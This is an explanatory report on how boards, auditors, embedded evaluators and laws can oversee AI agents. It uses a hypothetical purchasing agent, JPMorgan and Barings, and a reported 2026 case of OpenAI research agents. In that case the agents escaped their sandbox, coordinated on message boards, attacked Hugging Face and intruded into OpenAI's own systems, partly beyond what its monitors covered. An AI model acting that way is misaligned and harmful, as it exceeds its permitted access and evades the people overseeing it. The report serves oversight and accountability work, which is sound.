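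The manufacturer should therefore not let the purchasing agent or the agent's owner, R. Hughes, match the agent's orders with invoices. The accounts department can do this under a different manager, using invoices that suppliers send to it directly, not through the agent's mailbox.

How often to reconcile depends on how quickly the unit can do damage. Leeson traded without authority for about two and a half years, but a quarter of the eventual gross losses came on a single day. At its rate limit of ten orders an hour, the purchasing agent can commit up to £36 million in a 30-day month. If the accounts department compared the log with suppliers' confirmations daily instead of monthly, at most £1.2 million of orders would go unchecked between comparisons.

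## Getting the matter to the board in time

Suppose the manufacturer never built a monthly cap into its ordering software, and the purchasing agent places 60 orders a month, each for £4,900, with one steel supplier. A clerk in the accounts department adds them up and gets £294,000, which is £44,000 more than anyone below the board may approve. The clerk's manager, the finance director and the chief executive stand between the clerk and the board.

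Each person who must pass the news towards the board has ordinary reasons to hold on to it. The manager thinks the factory needed the steel anyway. The finance director wants to hear from R. Hughes, the agent's owner, who is on holiday. The chief executive wants to have a solution before telling the board about the problem. If each of the three passes on four out of five of the findings they receive, the board hears about 51 per cent of them (0.8³). A second route that avoids all three people and works only half the time would raise this to 76 per cent, provided the two routes fail for unrelated reasons.

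### Sixty days

News that does reach the board may arrive late. Say the accounts department takes three days to notice the overspending and five to make sure it is real, and the executives discuss it for another seven. The board meets every 90 days, so a finding that could be ready at any time waits 45 days on average:

3 + 5 + 7 + 45 = 60 days.

The agent commits £9,800 a day to the supplier, so it will commit another £588,000 in the 60 days before the board meets. Most of that is within its authority, since 102 of the 120 orders fit under the limit of £250,000 a month. The other 18, worth £88,200, exceed it. But an agent that was breaking into other companies' servers could also continue for 60 days before the board met.

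| Arrangement | Days until somebody can stop the agent | Further orders by then |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly board meeting, average wait | 60 | £588,000 |
| Quarterly board meeting, finding just misses one | 105 | £1,029,000 |
| Monthly board meeting, average wait | 30 | £294,000 |
| The board's chair hears two days after the assessment | 10 | £98,000 |
| Accounts may block the supplier at once | 3 | £29,400 |

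Waiting for the board to meet accounts for three quarters of the average delay. Cutting detection from three days to one through better monitoring would save only £19,600. The largest saving comes from letting somebody act before the board meets, because the board can then deliberate without the agent adding to the total.

In other cases, assessing the problem takes longest. OpenAI's staff saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand it until July, so more frequent board meetings would probably have made little difference. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations record the time between the first sign of a problem and an adequate assessment of it. A company that did this would at least know which stage to shorten.

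### Fixing the triggers beforehand

Anyone who has to decide on the day whether something is serious enough for the board will be tempted to wait. Stock exchanges avoid this by setting in advance the fall in prices at which trading halts. The manufacturer could write similar rules for its agents:

| What happens | Who must hear, and when | Who may stop what |
|---|---|---|
| An order breaks any limit | Hughes and the head of risk, the same day | Accounts blocks orders to that supplier |
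| Commitments pass a limit reserved for the board | The chair of the board's audit committee, within two days | The head of risk suspends the agent's ordering |
| The agent enters a system without permission, or alters a record or a monitor | The board's chair, within one day | Anyone on duty disconnects the agent |
| Nobody can explain an alert after five days | The chair of the audit committee, on the sixth day | The head of risk decides, and writes down why |

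The deadlines should run from the moment any employee first sees the problem. If they ran from the moment the problem was confirmed, the people assessing it could delay the report by prolonging the assessment. An early report may turn out to be wrong, so it should list what nobody has checked yet.

The last rule would have applied to OpenAI's message board if staff had treated it as unexplained. They might not have, because they thought they understood it. The third rule is safer in such a case because it depends on what the agent did, not on whether anyone found it puzzling.

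Stopping the purchasing agent also disrupts the factory, because the agent places about 133 orders a day and production soon stops without parts. The person on duty therefore needs a way to block one supplier or one tool without disconnecting everything. A rule should also require someone who does not depend on the agent's work to approve a restart. Otherwise the owner, who wants the work done, can switch the agent back on the next morning.

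An agent can cause problems while doing what its designers asked and breaking no limit. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Sharma describes a purchasing agent that negotiates prices so low that an essential supplier collapses. The manufacturer would need triggers based on results to catch this, such as a complaint from a supplier or a sudden drop in the number of firms willing to sell to it. Sharma also suggests a drill in which management has to defend one of an agent's important decisions as if under a subpoena. The manufacturer could use the same drill to test its escalation route by planting a harmless breach and timing how long it takes the chair to hear about it.

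A change to the agent can matter as much as a breach. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, recommends that boards treat significant model updates, changes of provider and new connections to other software as possible reasons to reopen an approval. She also warns about new uses, such as ranking documents with a program adopted to summarise them. This is good advice, but someone still has to decide which updates are significant. If the agent's owner decides, the owner regains the discretion that the triggers removed.

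Staff should be able to report a problem without going through the executive it concerns. At the manufacturer, a clerk who thinks the finance director is keeping the £294,000 matter from the board should be able to write directly to the chair of the audit committee. The two OpenAI employees who warned top executives about monitoring were writing to the people who wanted the tests to go ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it. Without that protection, few people would bypass an executive.

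### JPMorgan's 330 breaches

The American bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office held them in what it called the "synthetic credit portfolio". The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March 2013 that the portfolio had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months, and that the office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April 2012.

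That is almost three breaches a day, so the system did give warnings. The bank responded partly by changing how it measured the risk. Dawn reports that the Senate investigators found emails in which a quantitative engineer explained how to rearrange the models to mask the growing danger. The subcommittee's senior Republican, John McCain, said the bank had labelled the portfolio a hedge, meaning protection against other losses, when the bank was trading for profit.

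Communication failed in at least two places at JPMorgan. According to the SEC's order against the bank, the group that checked traders' valuations in the Chief Investment Office failed to pass significant information to the management of the office and the bank. JPMorgan then misstated its first-quarter results. The SEC also found inadequate communication between senior management and the board's audit committee. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update*, from the bank's own review, calls the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" in that quarter poor.

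The losses appeared to take J.P. Morgan's directors completely by surprise, according to Fortune (2013). The board had a Risk Policy Committee, whose stated job was to oversee how the chief executive and senior management assessed and managed risk (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Where Was J.P. Morgan's Board?*, 2013). Such a committee can easily end up hearing about risk only from the people it oversees.

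The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, said most of the problems had not reached the top of the bank. But Senate investigators said the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had at one point ordered the bank to stop sending daily profit-and-loss reports to one of its main regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Dimon denied having been misleading. The regulator had other information, including notice of the limit breaches, and the investigators criticised it for missing these warning signs.

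A trigger based on the total number of breaches might have helped more than sending each of the 330 to the directors, who would soon have stopped reading them. For example, a rule that the tenth breach in a month goes to the board would have alerted the directors within the first few days of an average month at that rate. A similar rule should cover any change to a risk model that brings a unit back under its limit.

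JPMorgan's internal review also had an awkward reporting line, because its chief author worked directly for Dimon, as Gandel (2013) points out in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*. The review stated that its views on Dimon matched his own conclusions. It may still have been right about him, and the board had its own review committee and advisers following the work. The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012 but had not replaced any of its own members by mid-January 2013.

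### Safety committees at the laboratories

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has gained power since the company created it. In May 2024 it could only make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI wrote that from then on the committee and the full board could delay a release until they had dealt with safety concerns.

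Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require changes to reduce a risk and can halt a release. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that OpenAI has not said when or why the committee acted.

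Both of those delays concerned releases, but the July intrusion happened in tests before any release. The agreements also give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, which might cover a test or a training run. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets that right. The advocacy groups add that the safety framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and EU law mostly covers models used outside the company. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework does cover internal use, but breaking it does not carry the same legal penalties.

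The groups found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. It may have staff whom OpenAI has never mentioned. But a committee that relies on the company's executives for all its information is in much the same position as JPMorgan's directors.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join both the company's and the nonprofit's boards. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as a director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer at the company. The difference matters because the restructuring agreements require a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit board, and Christiano appears to fill that role. He keeps a post at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation,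 where he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as the company described it in 2023, consists of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees' main power is therefore over appointments, not over particular models or tests. That power may lead to a more careful board over several years, but it can't do much about an agent that escapes control over a weekend unless the directors the trustees chose have already decided who may stop it.

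Even a good committee needs to hear about ordinary events. Helen Toner complained that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A one-line rule to tell the directors before releasing a product to the public would have covered this. Bret Taylor's reply dealt with Altman's removal, not the launch.

The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to divide responsibility for serious risks into four parts. A board committee, for instance, oversees the risks, and the managers whose work creates the risks are responsible for handling them. Someone such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors those managers, and internal or outside auditors check that the arrangement works. The code also gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office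 after they learn their model was involved. A laboratory that followed the manufacturer's timetable would have to tell the regulator about seven weeks before it told its own directors.

### What surveys of boards measure

There is little evidence on how often directors elsewhere hear about AI incidents. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed corporate secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance professionals. According to CIO Dive, 51 per cent of boards had no rules or guidance on using AI, and 77 per cent of respondents said directors had received briefings or education on AI in the past six months. CIO Dive does not give the number of respondents.

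These figures mostly concern directors' own use of AI, such as whether they may put confidential board papers into a chatbot. A board without such rules might still have excellent ones for the company's AI purchasing agent. Directors also don't learn what the company's agents did last month from a briefing on how language models work. A more useful survey would ask when the board last heard about an unauthorised action by an AI agent, and how long after the event.

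The same article cites a survey of finance executives by Avalara, which sells AI tax software. Only 7 per cent said their organisation focused more on governing AI than on adopting it quickly, while 92 per cent felt pressure to show a return on the investment. Avalara has an interest in the subject, but the result fits its chief executive's statement that six weeks spent building controls don't show up as progress in a board update.

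### The proposal in *Who Can Say No?*

In an October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every organisation that builds or uses advanced AI to say publicly who can stop it. An adequate answer includes a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a way of stopping the AI that somebody has used or tested. An organisation that has never stopped anything should say so. By this standard, OpenAI's committee has a name and two formal requests for delay, but outsiders know too little about those requests to tell what it took to prompt one.

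The paper proposes three measures. First, each important decision would have a named owner and a record of the evidence, who objected and what happened to the objection. This record would be written before anyone acts on the decision. Second, a shared industry fund would pay for a supervisor inside each laboratory who could halt certain actions. Third, a concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Whoever can halt actions would not report to the chief executive.

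Under the third, a laboratory publishes how long each generation of model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was set beforehand. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every four months, and its one review team needs six months for each. The first review ends six months after its model is finished, the second eight months after, and the third ten. When the first review ends, the second model is two months old and the third is half built. Rosenbacke and colleagues call findings that pile up in this way review debt. They want the laboratory to state in advance what it must finish checking before it takes the next step, but they don't claim that checking must be faster than building.

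The paper calls for records of which incidents staff classed as minor. Under that proposal, somebody would have had to sign the decision on 27 June to let OpenAI's hacking test continue, and give a reason for it. Writing the reason down might have made that person look again at the message board, though there is no way to know.

The supervisor would have had a harder time, because the proposed stop list includes allowing agents to operate outside a sandbox, but nobody at OpenAI allowed it. The list also needs to include finding agents outside the sandbox. The two published times would not have helped in June either, since they describe a whole generation of models and the trouble developed over a few weeks.

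For now the paper asks laboratories only to publish, which each could do alone. The supervisor would need a contract, and a law if it is to last. The paper admits that even a supervisor with real powers may not use them. Its example is the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. The paper supports its case with fifty older institutions, from referees to bank supervisors, but says these are illustrations, not proof that the measures would work for AI. Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if organisations take up the idea.

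### Scapegoats and overload

A name on a record also gives an organisation somebody to blame. At Knight Capital, a record naming only the technician who missed one server would have left out the managers who had kept the old function. At the manufacturer, Hughes owns the purchasing agent, but somebody else may have decided that the monthly cap was too expensive to build, and the record should name that person too.

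People who expect blame also change what they do. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. The owner of an AI agent could do something similar by referring every doubtful order to the board, so that any mistake becomes the board's. They propose judging a decision by what its owner knew and how the owner treated objections, even if it turned out badly. This would help, but it is hard to do after a large loss, when everyone knows the outcome.

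Sending the board too many reports is as dangerous as sending too few. If the manufacturer has 50 agents and each sets off three reportable events a quarter, discussing all 150 for five minutes each would take twelve and a half hours. The board might have half an hour, so the head of risk has to handle most of these events without passing them on.

The board can still check that the right events reach it. Each quarter it could receive the totals, a list of missed deadlines and two or three cases in full. Someone outside senior management, perhaps the internal auditor, could also pick ten events at random from those handled below board level. If 5 of 150 such events each quarter should have gone to the board, a sample of ten has about a 30 per cent chance of including at least one, and four quarterly samples have about a 75 per cent chance. When a sample includes one, the directors can ask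 who decided to keep it from them and have somebody read the other 140 events from that quarter.

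## Having the arrangement checked by independent auditors

The internal auditor who samples ten events a quarter for the manufacturer's board works for the manufacturer, as do the people who built the purchasing agent, wrote its limits and read its alerts. They may all be careful and still share a mistaken belief, such as that the monthly cap has been in force continuously since March.

Monitoring shows whether an order broke a rule. An auditor also examines whether the rule does what the board wanted, whether the software applied it every day, and whether news of a failure would have reached anyone. It helps that the auditor neither built the agent nor runs it, because people who have spent months on a system tend to test it for the failures they have already thought of.

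### Four kinds of auditor

An organisation can use its own internal auditors or pay an outside firm. AI laboratories have also begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for months with nearly the same access as an employee. Regulators can check some organisations without an invitation.

| Auditor | What they can see | Whom they depend on | What they can do if management disagrees |
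|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Nearly everything, all year | The organisation, which pays their salary | Take the dispute to the board's audit committee |
| Paid outside auditor | Whatever the contract covers, usually for some weeks | The client, which can hire another firm next year | Refuse to give a clean opinion, or resign |
| Embedded evaluator | Much of what employees see, for months | The company, which grants the access | Publish, within agreed limits, or leave |
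| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | The government | Order changes, impose fines or go to court |

The regulator has the most power but often knows the least about what to ask for. An internal auditor knows where the records are but can't force an executive to act on them. A board with a risky AI agent should probably have an internal auditor watch it all year and an outsider check the internal auditor's work.

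### An audit of the purchasing agent

Suppose the manufacturer has built the £250,000 monthly cap, and in October 2026 the board's audit committee hires an outside firm to check it. They first agree that the scope is to establish whether the agent committed more than £250,000 in a month to any supplier between July and September without the board's approval. The firm may look at orders, emails, invoices and every change to the ordering software. R. Hughes, the agent's owner, should not write the scope, because an owner could exclude the emails, and the firm would then miss any promises the agent made in them.

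A test of design examines whether a control would achieve its aim if it worked perfectly. The auditor reads the rule and finds that the software adds up orders by supplier number. Two subsidiaries of one steel group have different numbers, so the agent could commit £500,000 a month to the group without the software refusing any orders. The programmer followed the specification, but the board had meant the limit to cover the whole group.

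A test of operation examines whether the control actually worked. In a copy of the ordering system, the auditor submits 52 orders of £4,900 to one supplier, and the software refuses the last. This shows only that the cap works today, and the software's change history shows that an engineer switched it off for an upgrade from 25 to 28 August, when the agent placed about 530 orders. A random sample of 25 orders from the quarter would have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one from those four days, but that order would look normal on its own. The auditor instead adds up August's orders by supplier and finds that one supplier's total was £268,000, which is over the cap.

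The auditor then replays some of the recorded actions. The cap is ordinary software, so the same order and running total should always produce the same result. If they don't, somebody has changed either the rule or the record.

Replaying the agent's own choices is harder, since an AI model may choose differently each time. To check an order placed with the supplier whose safety certificate had lapsed, the auditor gives the agent the same web pages ten times, and it picks that supplier eight times. The original order was evidently not a chance result, though the replay doesn't explain why the agent favors that supplier. The auditor also needs saved copies of the pages and the original model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

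A finding should state the rule, what happened, why, and who must fix it by when. Here, commitments to one supplier exceeded the board's limit by £18,000 because an engineer had switched off the cap and no alert reached the head of risk. The head of IT has until 30 November to add an alert. Hughes objects that the factory needed the steel. The auditor prints his objection beside the finding and sends both to the audit committee. Where the records can't settle a question, the auditor should report it as unresolved instead of recording a pass.

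In December the auditor returns, switches off the cap in the test copy and checks whether the new alert arrives. An email from the engineer saying that everything works would not be enough, because recommended fixes are not always made. Barings, for example, never carried out its own auditors' recommendation about Nick Leeson.

### When a passed test expires

An audit describes the agent the auditor tested. The manufacturer may be running a different one within weeks, although not every change to the agent affects every audit result.

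| What changes | Results that expire | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces model 4.2 with 4.3 | Replays of the agent's choices | Tests of the spending caps, which run in other software |
| The agent gains the right to edit supplier records | Design of the monthly cap, because the agent could enter one supplier twice | The limit on single orders |
| The limit on single orders rises to £10,000 | Any estimate of how fast losses can grow | Design of the monthly cap |
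| The IT department upgrades the ordering software | Operation of every cap | Replays of the agent's choices |
| Hughes leaves | The test of whether alerts reach the owner | Tests of the software |

If the manufacturer makes a significant change every six weeks and has one audit a year, the audit fully describes the running agent for only about six weeks of the year. Repeating only the tests that each change invalidates costs much less than a new audit. The auditor can attach to the opinion a hash of the model version, instructions and permissions, so that software can mark the audit as out of date when any of them change. The hash will not detect a change that the vendor makes without telling anyone.

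When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it tied its opinion to a particular version of the text. It issued an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another if the final wording affected its opinion. The argument it reviewed concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so the review did not cover Claude Opus 5.5, which METR was evaluating by September.

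### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They had planned to stay for two days but made three visits totalling six days. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and asked them to examine whether the hacking test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement excluded the message boards in May, the agents' further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the company's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. The investigators had agreed not to ask why staff let a flagged test continue or whom they told, which are the things a board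 would most want to know.

The investigators' first dataset was badly incomplete. It consisted of about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face. Only three of these came from agents whose transcripts were in the dataset. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the coverage at roughly 30 per cent. It invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The combined set covered a little over 90 per cent of the message board's activity.

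This could have happened without OpenAI hiding anything. An auditor who studies only the records supplied can't tell what is missing, and the team would have missed most of the attack without the check on the message board.

In July METR had described the access that a thorough investigation would need, as The Decoder reported. It got part of it.

| What METR wanted | What the team had in August |
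|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with small gaps in most |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, since the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to find the cause | Nothing, for the same reason |

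OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant the investigators could not replay the behaviour of the agents that mattered most.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. OpenAI commented on drafts four times, and the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

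METR acknowledges that its investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. The investigators stand by their substantive claims.

Critics have refused to call the report independent because OpenAI set the scope, could cut the text and will decide whom to invite next time. Some also thought the team was far too small, and objected that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. These criticisms are fair, and METR itself supplied most of the facts behind them. They don't justify ignoring the findings, many of which are unflattering to OpenAI. But the report is much better evidence about the agents than about the company that ran them.

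A reviewer can at least tell readers whether a company's redactions were reasonable. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it had the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this access on the grounds that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, and testing the model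 alone won't reveal that a monitor misses some of the model's activity.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data or confidential exchanges with lawyers, and they can see the models' architecture only if Anthropic approves it. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and may redact only narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive. These terms are clearly better than those METR had at OpenAI in August.

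OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. He is right that this differs from an employee's access. An employee can come across a worrying file by chance, but an evaluator who has to request each dataset must first know it exists.

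A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months testing four claims. The team will follow the method in Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which the developer makes a specific claim about safety and the evaluator publicly tries to confirm or refute it. One claim is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's intentions during internal use. A single well-documented attempt would refute this claim, but confirming it is much harder because OpenAI's monitors could not check all of its internal agent traffic.

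OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Employees also have to be willing to talk, because evaluators inside the building won't learn much from people who are afraid to be seen with them. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the end of September, wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries reporting by CNBC, adds that OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to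 working with outside assessors.

Who pays the auditors is also unsettled. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies give it access and credits. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and the credits from OpenAI were worth little more than half a per cent of that. The credits are therefore unlikely to sway METR. Its own remarks about drafting suggest that the prospect of losing access is a more serious pressure.

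Anthropic writes that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate and hold no equity in it. Yet it pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory with which they have other significant business. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

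Laboratories have real reasons to limit evaluators' access. Attackers stole a key for public AI models from METR in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators may also work for a laboratory's competitors.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

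### Three gaps in the law

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the law treats AI that a company uses only internally. It compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU AI Act with its code of practice, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. It identifies three gaps: unclear scope, assessments tied to fixed points in time, and regulators who know much less than the companies.

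SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model will get around its overseers. Developers must also review these assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The federal bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without complying would not apply to a model that never leaves the company.

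The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act applies but argues that it probably does. Article 2(1) covers providers who put a system "into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company both develops and uses solely for scientific research. On Apollo's narrow reading, a model built only to simulate how a fruit fly walks would be exempt, but one that helps to develop the next commercial product would not. Kwon and Casper reach much the same view, but they rely on Apollo's analysis, so their agreement adds little independent support.

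Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service. If Apollo is right, the Act may not have covered the research model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI was still testing it. That would be odd for a law partly meant to prevent such accidents, though the code of practice calls for signatories to manage serious risks throughout a model's life.

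The second gap is timing. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of internal risks every quarter. By METR's account, the main message board behind the Hugging Face attack appeared on 8 July and the attack was over by 13 July, so all of it could fall between two summaries. Companies must also explain what changes to a model would lead them to disclose more, but they choose the criteria. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. No single adjustment seems important enough to report, yet by March the model may be able to do considerably more. The EU code's requirements depend on changes rather than dates, but the company judges whether a change is material.

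Regulators may not know what to ask about either. The federal bill would let them request code, training data and the model itself, but only from companies they already know to be covered. The RAISE Act requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the models they run internally. Both state laws call for summaries instead of the underlying test results, and neither provides for independent verification.

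Kwon and Casper set out possible remedies without choosing among them. A law could apply whenever an internal system does work the company relies on, reaches sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. The July tests would have met the last condition, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that block hacking. But regulators would struggle to verify such conditions. A limit based on the total computing power a model uses would be easier to check but might miss a dangerous model that needs little computing power.

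### Which promises bind

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. A company that ignored it might be embarrassed, but the accord gives nobody a legal means to enforce it.

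| Commitment | What it asks for | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of internal risks; critical safety incidents reported within 15 days | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries; registration; critical safety incidents reported within 72 hours | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Control of serious risks from the most capable models | Yes, but its reach over internal use is unsettled |
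| White House accord | An independent auditor or evaluator | No |
| Amodei's and Altman's pledges | Evaluators with access like an employee's | No |
| The laboratories' agreements with evaluators | Agreed access and publication terms | At most between the parties |

Both state laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report concerns, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent. But reports and whistleblowers only help once somebody inside the company has recognised a problem, and OpenAI did not recognise its problem until July.

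CNBC noted that the promises left open how companies would pay evaluators, how much the evaluators could see and to whom they would report. A board can settle the last question without waiting for a law. If the evaluator's contract requires the full findings to go directly to the audit committee before management comments on them, the directors can compare those findings with the version management wants to publish.

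## Who answers in law when the board did not know

Suppose the auditors report that the purchasing agent placed 60 orders of £4,900 with one steel supplier in a month. The first 51 together stayed within the board's limit of £250,000. The other nine, worth £44,100, needed the board's approval but did not get it. The price of steel has since fallen, and the directors want to cancel those nine.

Contract law decides whether a manufacturer must buy steel that its AI agent ordered without the board's knowledge, and it mostly ignores whose fault the order was. The manufacturer may therefore have to buy the steel even if it did nothing wrong. Fault matters more when an agent harms somebody, for instance by breaking into a server. It is harder to make a director pay personally than to make the company pay, and how much harder depends on the country, so the company may be at fault without any director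 being liable.

### Whether the manufacturer must pay for the steel

In the United States, the starting point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. Section 14, in the version published by the Massachusetts General Court (*Section 14*), allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

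According to the Act's official comments, if no human intended to make a contract at the time, the intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use. The comments treat such a program as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within their preset instructions, but they foresaw that some might one day act autonomously and expected courts to adapt the definition. The purchasing agent is probably closer to such autonomous programs than to the ordering systems of 1999.

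A Massachusetts court would therefore not excuse the manufacturer just because nobody at the company knew about the 52nd order. If the court treats the agent as a tool, the order is the manufacturer's own. If it borrows from the law on human agents, the manufacturer is still bound when its own conduct gave the supplier good reason to believe that the agent had authority. The manufacturer had accepted and paid for dozens of identical orders, and the supplier had never heard of the board's limit.

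Under the same Act, a message counts as received once it reaches the system the recipient uses for such messages, even if no individual is aware of it. If the supplier emails the agent's mailbox to ask whether the manufacturer really wants so much steel, and the agent replies that it does, the manufacturer has received the question even though no person there has read it. The exchange strengthens the supplier's position.

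English law reaches much the same result. In 2007, the High Court held insurers to policies they had let a program issue under criteria they had set, even while they were unaware of the policies. The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on this case in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute about trading programs. The manufacturer also set its criteria in advance, and the only one it built into the software was a limit of £5,000 an order.

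### Orders that nobody could have expected

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts commercial law for countries to adopt, completed a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide in 2025 (UNCITRAL, 2025). The law was written with AI in mind, but it has no force until a country enacts it.

Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines whose action it is. Without one, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome alone does not change this. A court can identify that person by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who gained from the action. In the steel case, these all point to the manufacturer. The manufacturer might still have a claim against the vendor that supplied the agent, which the Model Law leaves to other rules.

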